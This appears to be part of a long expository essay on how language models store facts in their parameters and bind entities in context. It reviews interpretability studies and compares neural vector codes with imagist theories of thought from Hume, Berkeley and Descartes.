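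The measurements of Basareh and colleagues match the counting argument well. As their datasets grew, the embedding table's share of all parameters rose from 25 to 99 percent. Their six largest datasets give between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter when every parameter is counted, and the figure appears to be levelling off. This is close to the value that Allen-Zhu and Li found with a different kind of data. The results show that thorough tuning allows a much narrower network to hold the same facts, but the totals give little support for Basareh and colleagues' suggestion that language models may have substantially more capacity than earlier estimates indicate.

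They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of relations, so more relations meant fewer entities with more facts each. One can calculate the parameter counts from the widths they found.

| Relations | Entities | Width | Parameters in the table | Other parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,216 | 6.0 | 55,300 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 15.3 | 47,100 | 3,100 | 2.1 |
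| 16 | 576 | 38.0 | 22,500 | 17,900 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 144 | 46.3 | 9,600 | 26,500 | 1.8 |

The width rises almost eightfold from the first row to the last because each embedding must hold more answers. With 64 relations, most of the parameters are no longer in the embedding table, but the network still stores about 2 bits per parameter. The total falls because an answer drawn from 144 entities contains less information than one drawn from 9,216.

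An embedding table with few rows can't store a large set of facts by itself. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes networks of width 128 that had to learn a random number for each pair of numbers from 1 to 512. With all weights trained, a network memorised 80 percent of the pairs and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. When the inner weights stayed random and the facts had to fit into the embeddings, it memorised 5 percent and stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. This drop is expected because each number has 512 answers, which take 4,608 bits in total, and a vector of width 128 would need 36 bits per entry to hold them.

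Since most names consist of several tokens, language models don't have a separate embedding row for each entity. If the vector at the end of a name is a sum of answers, the attention and MLP weights of earlier layers must have produced it, so the facts take up capacity in those weights rather than in the embedding table. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also handled multi-token names and still stored about 2 bits per parameter.

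Hu and colleagues extracted 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities from GPT-5.1. If the object of each fact could be any of these entities, the facts would contain about 790 million bits, which would fit into 400 million well-trained parameters. An entity has 24 facts on average, or about 500 bits, which a vector of width 4,096 could hold with an eighth of a bit per entry. This estimate leaves out the spelling of the names and everything else the model has learned, but it suggests that a large model has enough weights and is wide enough for facts on this scale.

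### Facts that follow from other facts

Random facts take the most capacity to store, because none of them helps to predict another. Basareh and colleagues also tested data with regularities. In one dataset, every relation is symmetric, like "sibling of", so half of the facts follow from the other half. In another, the third relation combines the first two, as "grandmother" combines "parent" and "mother", so a third of the facts follow from the rest.

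From 360 facts upward, the networks needed less width for both datasets than for random triples, but only with the full tuning. With only the learning rate and batch size tuned, they needed the same width for all three kinds of data, so a network that doesn't exploit a regularity may just be poorly trained. Basareh and colleagues don't explain how their networks exploited the rules. The combined relation is more puzzling, because a one-layer network has no obvious way to look up the parent first and then the parent's mother.

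### Chained questions

The selector has the same problem with the question "Who is the doctor of Ann's teacher?" Ann's embedding contains the code for her teacher, Ben, and the MLP can extract it. But the code for Ben's doctor is in Ben's embedding, which the network reads only when Ben's name appears in the text.

Ravfogel and colleagues analyse three ways to answer questions with k relations in a chain. First, the network can store the answers to all possible chains in each subject's embedding, but with R relations, each embedding must then hold Rᵏ answers. Second, it can keep the embeddings small and use an MLP to look up each step, which takes about one neuron per fact. Third, it can write out each intermediate answer before continuing, as language models do in a chain of thought. Once an intermediate answer such as "Ben" is in the text, the network can use its embedding like any other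 token's, so the next step is a question with a single relation.

| Method | Layers | Width grows as | Neurons per layer grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| MLP lookup at every step | k | log N + log R + k | NR |
| Written intermediate answers | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

With a million entities, ten relations and chains of three relations, Rᵏ log₂ N is about 20,000, NR is ten million and R log₂ N is about 200. Writing out the steps takes more time because the network must run once per step, but the network no longer needs a second copy of the facts.

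Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound for answering in a single pass, which they call nearly tight. It is tight at the extremes. If the embeddings are very small, the other weights must hold nearly all the facts, and those other weights can be small only if the embeddings have room for all the chains. In between, the bound is weak. With a million entities, ten relations and embeddings of 200 bits, each embedding has just enough room for its entity's own facts. For chains of two, the proof then requires only about 83,000 bits in the attention and MLP weights, although the facts contain 200 million. There may therefore be single-pass methods that need much less storage than the two in the table. Ravfogel and colleagues partly acknowledge this by leaving the middle range to future work.

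In their experiments, one-layer transformers of width 256 learned facts about 2,048 subjects. When trained to write out intermediate answers, they were almost perfect even on four-step chains with 16 relations. Without intermediate answers, accuracy dropped sharply as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct answering, because these networks had only one layer, while both single-pass methods in the table use a layer for every step. Large models have many layers and can sometimes combine two facts internally, but the studies that Ravfogel and colleagues cite found that they often struggle to.

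### From small networks to large ones

The largest network that Basareh and colleagues needed for their random triples has about 320,000 parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li's largest has half a billion. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than they believe English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. This is plausible because storage grew linearly with model size over a 500-fold range, but both the capacity and the amount of information in the texts are estimates. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) provides a little evidence from a larger pretrained model. It measured at least 2.00 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, added to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. This doesn't show how full the original weights were.

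*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of facts a model knows to estimate its size when the developer doesn't publish it. The paper cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which alone leaves the size uncertain by a factor of two. The range also applies only if training has filled the model to capacity.

Real training text is much less favourable to rare facts than these experiments. Basareh and colleagues found similar scaling when some facts were far more frequent than others, but even their rarest fact appeared in every pass, up to 40,000 times in all. A web crawl may mention an obscure village only a handful of times. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. After 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than after 100 exposures without the useless text. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored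 1.3 times less than that baseline. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so the useless text had been taking up much of the missing capacity.

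## Keeping track of entities introduced in the input

Suppose a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The model has to get the answer from the text, because its weights contain no information about this Ann. It must also encode which subject goes with which object, and not only each word's grammatical role, because Pete and Ann are both subjects and jam and pie are both objects.

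### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the network gives both members of a pair a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. "Pete" and "jam" get the first ID, and "Ann" and "pie" get the second. Each ID is a vector that the network adds to whatever else it encodes at that token:

x(Ann) = f(Ann) + b₂ and x(pie) = g(pie) + c₂.

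Here f(Ann) and g(pie) encode the person and the food, while b₂ and c₂ are the forms of the second ID for people and for foods. To find out what Ann loves, the network retrieves the food whose ID matches hers.

Binding IDs can use addition, unlike tensor products, because a transformer has a separate vector at every token, so the IDs of Pete and Ann never have to be added together.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea in LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta. They gave it texts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They subtracted the first country's vector from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries themselves average out, which leaves approximately c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their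 IDs. In the example with Ann, the model would then answer that she loves jam.

After the exchange, the share of answers that fitted the original text fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Exchanging the people's IDs instead had the same effect. Exchanging both brought the share back to at least 97 percent, as expected if only the match between IDs matters. Using random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

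The IDs reflect the order of the pairs, but they aren't simply the tokens' locations. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position codes so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, the answers stayed nearly the same. They also found that sums and multiples of ID vectors often work as IDs, as long as the two IDs in use are far enough apart. When the IDs were close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. This could be a problem for long lists, where many IDs have to share the same part of the space.

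The model seems to reuse its IDs across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts with three pairs by replacing the IDs with ones from another task. IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for IDs from the original task and 33 percent for guessing. IDs from short biographies gave only 47 percent. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in all sufficiently large models of two families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities differently.

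### Addresses, payloads and pointers

Matching IDs still have to lead to the right word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how attention does this, in a pattern they call a lookback. Applied to the question "What does Ann love?", it has five steps:

1. The model marks "Ann" as the second person and "pie" as the second food. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs.
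2. Attention copies Ann's ordering ID to "pie", where it serves as an address. The vector at "pie" also contains the food's own ordering ID, which is the payload.
3. When "Ann" appears in the question, attention copies her ordering ID from there to the last token, where it serves as a pointer.
4. The pointer produces a query that has a high dot product with the key produced by the address. Attention therefore copies the payload, "second food", to the last token.
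5. "Second food" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same mark at "pie", and this time attention copies the word.

The model processes the sentence before the question, so at that point it has no information about which word it will need. Storing an address with each payload lets the model select a payload after it has processed the question.

Prakash and colleagues used slightly longer stories, in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. To test the last step, they ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on two stories with different drinks, where the answer was the second drink in story A and the first drink in story B. They then replaced the vector at the last token of the run on A with the one from the run on B. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model named the first drink in story A. That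 drink was not the right answer to either story, so the vector from B must have carried something like "first drink" rather than the name of a drink. After layer 56, the same replacement made the model give the answer to story B in all 80 cases. Attention therefore replaces the ordering ID with the word between layers 52 and 56.

Similar experiments found the addresses and payloads at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. The account also held for two other models, one with 405 billion parameters. But each story contains only two characters and two objects, and Prakash and colleagues used only stories for which the models answered the questions correctly, so these experiments can't show how the mechanism handles more entities or what happens to it when a model answers incorrectly.

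### Three ways to find Ann

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups. They also varied which member of a group the question asks for. The earlier studies that described binding in short lists asked only for the last member, as in "What does Ann love?", whereas "Who loves pie?" asks for the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information that the last token could use to find Ann:

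- **Positional:** the number of the group. Pie is in the second group, so the model retrieves the person in the second group.
- **Lexical:** the word in the question. The model retrieves whichever person the text pairs with "pie".
- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer itself. The pointer came from "Ann" and leads back to "Ann".

All three lead to the same answer in ordinary text. To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of texts and moved the last token's vector from one to the other, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. In the running example, the text that receives the vector could be "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Joe loves ale, Tim loves tea. Who loves pie?" The text that supplies it could be "Joe loves tea, Ann loves pie, Pete loves ale, Tim loves jam. Who loves tea?"

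| Mechanism | What the supplied vector carries | Answer in the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | First group | Pete |
| Lexical | "Tea" | Tim |
| Reflexive | Pointer to Joe | Joe |
| None of them | Nothing that matters | Ann |

Joe is also the correct answer to the supplying text, so this test alone can't distinguish a pointer to Joe from the finished answer "Joe". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used supplying texts whose answer doesn't occur in the receiving text. If the supplying text had Max in place of Joe, for example, a pointer to Max would have nothing to point to in the receiving text, but a finished answer would still make the model output "Max". In gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, the model did not output the absent answer when they moved the vector just before retrieval, but it did when they moved the vector one layer later. The later result shows that the model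 could name somebody absent from the text, so the vector just before retrieval had carried a pointer.

### Why "Who loves pie?" needs another route

The reflexive mechanism seems roundabout, since the model apparently has to find Ann before it can retrieve her. It works this way because attention only brings in information from earlier tokens. For "What does Ann love?", the answer "pie" comes after "Ann" in the input, so the vector at "pie" can carry "Ann" as an address. For "Who loves pie?", the model computes the vector at the answer, "Ann", before it reads "pie", so that vector can't carry an address that would match a pointer made from "pie".

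The vector at "pie" can contain information about Ann, because attention copies a pointer to "Ann" forward to "pie" as the model reads the sentence. When "pie" appears again in the question, attention matches it with the first "pie" and copies the pointer to the question. Attention then copies the pointer to the last token, where it matches "Ann", and retrieves her name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in gemma-2-2b-it by blocking attention between particular tokens. When the question asked for the first member of a group, blocking attention from the question's entity to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 was enough to reduce accuracy to 6 percent. When the question asked for a later member, accuracy was still 90 percent after they blocked attention from the question's entity to every entity in the list, in all layers. The lexical route doesn't need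 the question's entity to attend back to the list because the word in the question already supplies the pointer.

The direction of attention rules out only the lexical route. The model could still use the group's number, which would probably be enough in short lists. It could also copy the name "Ann" to "pie" instead of a pointer to it, although the test with absent answers suggests that it doesn't. The reflexive mechanism becomes necessary when the group's number is no longer reliable.

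### What happens in a list of twenty

In gemma-2-2b-it, the group's number almost entirely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last of 20 groups. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20 percent of the answers. Many of the others were near misses, such as the person in the seventh group when the supplied vector indicated the sixth. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more exact, and mostly either retrieved their own target or had no effect. The model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first member of a group, on the lexical one when it was the last, and on both when it was a middle member.

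The pattern was similar in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. They tested two of the smaller models on all ten tasks, which included laboratory experiments, sports events and variables in a Python program. In the Qwen family, position became more reliable as the models got larger.

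Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = A·N(i; P, σ²) + B_L·[i = L] + C_R·[i = R].

P, L and R are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on P, with a width σ that depends on P's position in the list. Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights A, B and C come from fitting the formula to the model's probabilities, and B and C may vary with the position of the group.

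They scored the similarity between the predicted probabilities and the model's, from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

| Prediction for gemma-2-2b-it, music task | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with position indicating exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position alone, indicating exactly one group | 0.44 |

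Predicting from position alone does worse than treating all groups equally because it assigns all the probability to one group, which is often the wrong one. The 95 percent agreement is the similarity between distributions over the 20 groups, averaged over many transplants, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. It also applies only to transplants that made the mechanisms disagree. When position agreed with the lexical or reflexive mechanism, the model consistently gave the answer the two shared. A model can therefore answer questions about the middle of a list correctly even though it tracks position poorly there.

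### Failures of storage and failures of retrieval

When a model wrongly says that Joe loves pie, it may have failed to encode the right pairing, or it may have encoded it but retrieved the wrong entry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found some evidence of a failure in encoding. They trained linear probes to predict a group's position in the list from the vectors at its own tokens. The probes easily identified the first and last groups, but the middle groups overlapped, increasingly so in longer lists.

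However, storage alone can't explain why the middle is difficult. The vectors at the tenth group depend only on the text up to that point, so they are almost the same in a list of ten as in a list of 20. (The main difference is that the last group may follow an "and".) Yet position works well for the tenth group when the list ends there and badly when ten more groups follow. The later groups probably add similar position codes, so the pointer can no longer single out the right one. The codes were already too close together, but this causes errors only when the model has to choose among many of them. This explanation fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses IDs that are close together.

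Long stretches of irrelevant text also seem to cause retrieval failures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, position became nearly useless for retrieving groups in the first half of the list, except the first group, but remained more useful for the second half. Early groups have less filler before them than later groups do, so the filler can't have damaged their storage more. The lexical mechanism also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these effects may explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

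Prakash and colleagues produced a clearer case of failed retrieval by editing only one side of a lookback. Some of their stories state whether one character can see what the other does. The researchers tried to add this visibility to a story that lacked it by transplanting vectors from a matching story that had it. Between layers 24 and 31, the edit worked when they replaced the vectors at both the visibility sentence and the question and answer, but replacing either set alone had no effect. When only one set was replaced, the information about visibility was probably present, but the address came from one story and the pointer from the other, so they no longer matched.

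### The verbalizable workspace

The binding mechanisms don't determine whether a model can use all the information in its activations equally well. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it can't. They find a small part of the residual stream that is especially important for what the model can report and for multi-step reasoning. They call it a global workspace after a theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once.

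They find this part with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the vector at one token affects the final vectors at that token and all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J. Each word w in the vocabulary then has the direction

v_w = Jᵀu_w,

where u_w is the vector with which the model scores that word at the end. A vector that points along v_w makes the model more likely, on average, to produce w now or later. ("Word" here means a single token, so the lens has no direction for many names and longer expressions.)

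The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so the word directions together may cover the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define a vector's workspace part as its closest approximation by a sum of a few word directions with positive weights. They usually allow no more than 25 directions because they observed about that many meaningfully active at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at "only a few dozen concepts at a time". The workspace part accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

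This limit is on how many words the lens can show at one point in the computation, not on how many entities a model can keep track of in a text. The decomposition applies to one token's vector at one layer, and a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 such vectors in every layer.

The workspace part is small, but changing it has large effects. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer became "6". For 90 prompts that require inferring an unstated concept, they estimated a vector for that concept without using the lens and split it into its workspace part and the remainder. Replacing only the workspace part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases, while replacing only the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent.

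The swaps are less reliable than the best-known examples suggest. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, but only 76 of 192 similar swaps, which also involved months, animals and numbers, produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the workspace.

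The model also uses information outside the workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one. But when it had to continue a Spanish passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the same edit.

### Roles in the workspace

A list of active words doesn't show who did what to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the workspace still encodes this in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They used sentences like "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse was treated by the doctor", and versions in which the nurse treats the doctor. Each person appears in both roles and both positions, so a probe can't identify the role from word order alone.

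Linear probes were then trained to predict a person's role from the vector at the end of the sentence. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Information available to the probe | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.975 to 0.989 |
| Everything except the workspace part | 0.949 to 0.984 |
| Random subspace with as many dimensions as the workspace part | 0.589 to 0.643 |
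| Workspace part | 0.573 to 0.587 |

The models encode the roles almost entirely outside the workspace. Probes recover the roles slightly less well from the workspace than from a random subspace of the same size, and nonlinear probes didn't reverse this order. The comparison is a little uneven because the random directions are the same for every sentence, while the workspace directions change with the sentence. The result isn't very surprising, because each of the lens's directions belongs to a single word, and the vocabulary has no single word for "doctor as the one who treats".

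The probes were highly accurate on the full residual stream, but much of what they read at the end of the sentence may be specific to a particular pair of people, such as doctor and nurse, rather than a general direction for the role. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on two pairs and tested them on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every source of information. At the person's own token, accuracy was 59 to 64 percent on the full residual stream, compared with 51 to 52 percent on the workspace.

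Another experiment tested whether the models could still say who did what after the ten most active workspace directions were removed at a single layer. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the person's token reduced accuracy from 99 to 74 percent, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The model could still mostly answer a comparison question about which person matched a professional description, so the damage was largely specific to roles. In Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell only from 79 to 77 percent.

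Dawlah and colleagues conclude that removal harmed binding in one of the three models. The result for Gemma-3-12B is less clear. Its accuracy fell from 88 to 74 percent, but it also got worse at the comparison question, and removing the random subspace also did some damage. They set this result aside because the two questions weren't similar enough in difficulty to meet their requirement. This seems reasonable, but it leaves the effect on Gemma-3-12B undecided.

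The harm to Gemma-3-27B-IT is consistent with the probe results, because later layers may need the word "doctor" in the workspace to state who did the treating, even if the role is encoded elsewhere. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change roles by pushing the vectors along fitted directions, but this affected binding no more than control edits did. This is only weak evidence that the directions are irrelevant, because a simpler check, replacing one person with another in the workspace, also failed in all three models. They edited only one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues often edited a range of layers.

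### Images with many objects

Binding also matters in images. An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, convert an image into a series of vectors, and these vectors have to preserve which features belong to the same object.

In 2024, Declan Campbell and colleagues tested several of these models, including GPT-4o, on images with increasing numbers of simple objects. The models could find an object with a unique colour among many others. But when only the target's combination of colour and shape was unique, they did worse as the number of objects grew. When describing images, they sometimes reported objects that weren't there. For example, they might report a blue square in an image with a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. These errors depended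 on how many such sets of three the image contained, not just on the number of objects.

People make similar mistakes when they see an image only briefly. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed in 1982 that observers whose attention was elsewhere often combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another. People can also tell how many objects there are at a glance only when there are about four or fewer. Given more time, they can look at one object after another, which avoids most of these errors. Campbell and colleagues therefore compare the models' limits with those of rapid human vision rather than careful viewing.

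Later work has begun to look for the source of the errors. In 2025, Rim Assouel and colleagues reported that vision-language models use something like binding IDs for objects in images, based on an object's location rather than its appearance. They traced binding errors to failures of this system. Also in 2025, Amirmohammad Izadi and colleagues drew horizontal lines across images and told the models to go through them row by row. This improved search and counting, but instructions without the lines were not enough. This suggests that at least some of the errors arise in storage, when the model first converts the image into vectors, because better instructions should have helped the model retrieve the objects if the vectors had already kept them apart.

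## Comparison with imagist accounts of thought

According to imagism, to think of something is to have a mental image of it or of an example of it. Aristotle wrote that it is impossible to think without an image, and until about a century ago most Western theories of the mind gave images a central role. A neural network's activation vector for the Eiffel Tower, unlike a mental image, doesn't look like the tower. But imagists face a problem much like the one that networks pose, because people can think of a vast number of things but can picture only a few at a time.

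The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes two meanings of "mental image": the experience of seeming to see something that isn't there, and a picture-like representation in the mind or brain that may cause this experience. The experience doesn't require an inner picture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* gives the analogy of a box that displays a rabbit on its surface. The box could contain a slide projector, or a computer that stores only zeros and ones.

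### Versions of imagism

The most ambitious version of imagism holds that all thought consists of images. Thomas Hobbes described thinking as a "trayne of imaginations", in which one image leads to the next. David Hume held that ideas differ from perceptions only in force and vivacity, and he seems to have believed that thinking consists in having such ideas. *On Imagism about Phenomenal Thought* (Sundström, 2011) mentions related recent theories by Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz, according to which all human thinking involves sensory processes, conscious or unconscious.

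A second version covers only conscious thought. Researchers in Würzburg tested it in 1901 by asking people what went through their minds between hearing a word and responding to it. One subject heard "metre", answered "trochee", and reported that something he couldn't describe as an image had come to mind in between. Edward Titchener ran similar experiments in the United States with observers he had trained, who reported only faint images and bodily sensations. Both laboratories found what their directors expected, and two of the four subjects in the Würzburg experiment were the experimenters. The dispute did more to discredit introspection than to settle whether thoughts without images exist.

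Sundström examines a much narrower claim, that people can use some concepts of sensory qualities, such as a particular blue, only while they see or visualise the quality. He finds the claim intuitive but argues that there is no good reason to accept it. While looking at an off-white page, he thinks that the light blue he normally sees on his computer's desktop is pretty. He is thinking about light blue without experiencing it. A defender can reply that seeing light blue makes a different concept of the same colour available, and Sundström spends most of his paper arguing that no plausible way of telling concepts apart supports this reply. Even if the narrow claim were true, it would not show that people need an image to think of Paris.

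The most modest version of imagism treats imagery as one format among several. Most traditional objections to imagism don't apply to this version, because other formats can represent whatever images can't. Allan Paivio, for example, proposed that human memory uses both an image code and a verbal code. He found that people remember words that easily evoke images, such as "cat", better than words like "truth", even when they aren't trying to form images. Other psychologists objected that something else about these words might explain the difference.

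### Figures with a thousand sides

In the last of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes compared a triangle with a figure of a thousand sides. He could picture the triangle easily, but his image of the other figure was so confused that it would have served equally well for one with ten thousand sides. He still understood that the figure had exactly a thousand. The image helps so little because a regular figure with a thousand sides is almost a circle. If its corners lie on a circle with a radius of one metre, its sides are never more than 0.005 millimetres from the circle.

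The speckled hen raises a related problem. Someone who glances at a speckled hen sees many speckles but no particular number of them, and a mental image of a hen seems equally indefinite. In 1969, Daniel Dennett made a similar argument about a tiger's stripes. People who picture a tiger usually can't say how many stripes it has. If every picture of a tiger has a definite number of stripes, a mental image without a definite number can't be a picture.

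The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to the tiger objection. The image may have a definite number of stripes that people fail to count, as they would if they saw a real tiger for only a moment. Jerry Fodor also pointed out that a blurred picture may have no definite number of stripes. These replies seem good enough to defend picture-like images against the tiger objection, but they don't help with Descartes's figure, because he knows exactly how many sides it has and can't get that number from his image.

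A vector code can avoid both problems. A network could encode the number of sides as a value along one direction, or as a sum of vectors that each bind a digit to its position. It could also represent a tiger without encoding any number of stripes.

### Berkeley's triangle

George Berkeley argued in *The Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) that nobody can form a general idea. He could imagine a man with two heads, or the upper half of a man joined to the body of a horse, but any man he imagined had to have a particular colour, height and posture. A general idea of a triangle would have to be equilateral, isosceles and scalene, "all and none of these at once", and he thought no such thing could exist.

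Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, called this one of the greatest recent discoveries and defended it with three arguments:

- The exact length of a line isn't something separate from the line, so nobody can think of the line and leave out its length.
- Every perception has a definite quantity and quality. Ideas are copies of perceptions, so they must be equally definite.
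- A triangle without definite sides and angles can't exist. What can't exist can't be clearly conceived, so there is no idea of such a triangle.

In each case, Hume infers what must be true of the idea from what is true of the object or the perception. This is reasonable if ideas represent things by sharing their properties, since an idea of a triangle would then need angles of its own. The inference fails for codes that represent things in other ways, such as sentences and vectors, which can represent a triangle without specifying which kind.

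Suppose the first entry of a four-entry vector encodes having three sides, and the other three encode being equilateral, isosceles (exactly two equal sides) or scalene. The vector [1, 0, 0, 0] then represents a triangle without specifying its kind. Averaging the vectors for the three kinds gives [1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓]. The first vector is Berkeley's "none of these" and the second is his "all of these". Neither is paradoxical, because a vector can have definite entries without representing a definite kind of triangle. Whether the zeros mean "unknown" or "no" depends on how the network's later layers use them.

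Hume also denied that anyone can think of the shape of a white marble globe without thinking of its colour. He said that people learn to distinguish the two by comparing the white globe with a black globe and a white cube. Researchers use similar comparisons to find features in networks. If each object's vector is the sum of a vector for its shape and one for its colour, then subtracting the black globe's vector from the white globe's removes the shape and leaves the difference between the colours. The resulting vector represents a difference in colour without representing any particular shape, and Hume thought no idea could do that.

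### Things present "only in power"

In Hume's account, the word "triangle" brings to mind an image of one particular triangle and triggers a habit, or "custom", of recalling others when they are needed. He wrote that the others are "not really and in fact present to the mind, but only in power". If someone pictures an equilateral triangle and claims that the three angles of any triangle are equal, images of other triangles come to mind and show that the claim is false.

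Hume treated large numbers in the same way. People who mention a thousand usually have no adequate idea of it, but they can produce one from their idea of the decimal system. Hume doesn't require people to picture every side of a thousand-sided figure or every possible triangle, so neither example refutes him.

The power to recall images resembles retrieval in a neural network. A network can store millions of facts in its weights, but each input causes only a few of them to affect its activations. Hume also observed that the habit sometimes fails, mostly with complicated ideas, and that people then reason badly. Similarly, a network can store a fact but fail to retrieve it when it is needed to answer a question.

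Hume couldn't say how the habit works, and he called the power to collect the right ideas "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". An associative memory could be the mechanism for part of it, since a key can retrieve a stored value without a search through the others. But it doesn't explain how a general claim retrieves a counterexample rather than just any example. The key would have to combine "triangle" with something like "unequal angles", and something would first have to produce that key.

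The comparison also reveals a weakness in Hume's account. He says that the image of an equilateral triangle one inch high can accompany the words "figure", "rectilineal figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle". If the same image accompanies all five words, the habits must distinguish the five thoughts, so they explain more of the thinking than the image does. An imagist could accept this and say that thinking still requires some image, but the image's purpose would be less clear.

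### How much fits at once

According to Hume, people commonly reasoned that the idea of a man must represent either all sizes at once, which would take an infinite mind, or no particular size. Superposition allows something in between, because one vector can represent several items at once. By the earlier estimate for random directions, a vector of width 4,096 could hold about 43 of the 1.6 million entities in the GPT-5.1 collection, or about one entity for every 95 numbers in the vector, with one false positive on average.

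A picture usually gives each object its own region. A picture of a million pixels can show 10,000 objects if each takes up a square of 10 by 10 pixels, which is 100 numbers per object. So the vector isn't much more compact than the picture when all the items are present. The vector's advantage is that any direction can stand for any entity. A viewer could hardly tell 1.6 million people and places apart in pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, and many villages would look much the same at any size.

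Pictures have a different advantage in that they bind properties by location. In a picture of a red square and a blue circle, the red is where the square is, so no extra code is needed to match colours to shapes. A picture of cats chasing dogs also differs from one of dogs chasing cats. A plain sum of vectors loses this information, so a network has to add roles or binding IDs to keep it.

But location can't express every way the parts of a thought combine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of imagism often ask how an image could represent "not", "or" or "if". A picture without John in it could mean that John isn't here, but it could equally well be about something else. It is also unclear how an image of "A or B" would differ from one of "A and B". A vector code can have roles for the two halves of "if P, then Q", much as it has roles for subject and object. An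 imagist could add symbols to the picture, such as a line through John's face for "not", but these would work by convention rather than by resemblance.

### Composite photographs and averaged vectors

In the late 1870s, Francis Galton combined several portraits into one image. He lined up the faces and photographed each portrait onto the same plate for a fraction of the usual exposure time. Features that the faces shared came out clearly, and individual peculiarities faded. Galton thought that general ideas might form in the mind in a similar way.

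A digital version of his method makes the comparison with networks exact. A digital photograph is a vector of brightness values, and a composite is the average of several such vectors. The question is whether one can identify the original portraits from the composite.

Suppose each portrait has length 1 and any two portraits have an overlap of 0.9, because all faces look alike in many ways. In a composite of eight, the score of each portrait that went into it is

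(1 + 7 × 0.9)/8 = 0.9125,

while a portrait that didn't has a score of 0.9. Real portraits differ in how much they resemble each other, and these differences would easily hide a gap of 0.0125. If the eight vectors were orthogonal to each other and to all the rest, the scores would be 0.125 and 0, a gap ten times as large.

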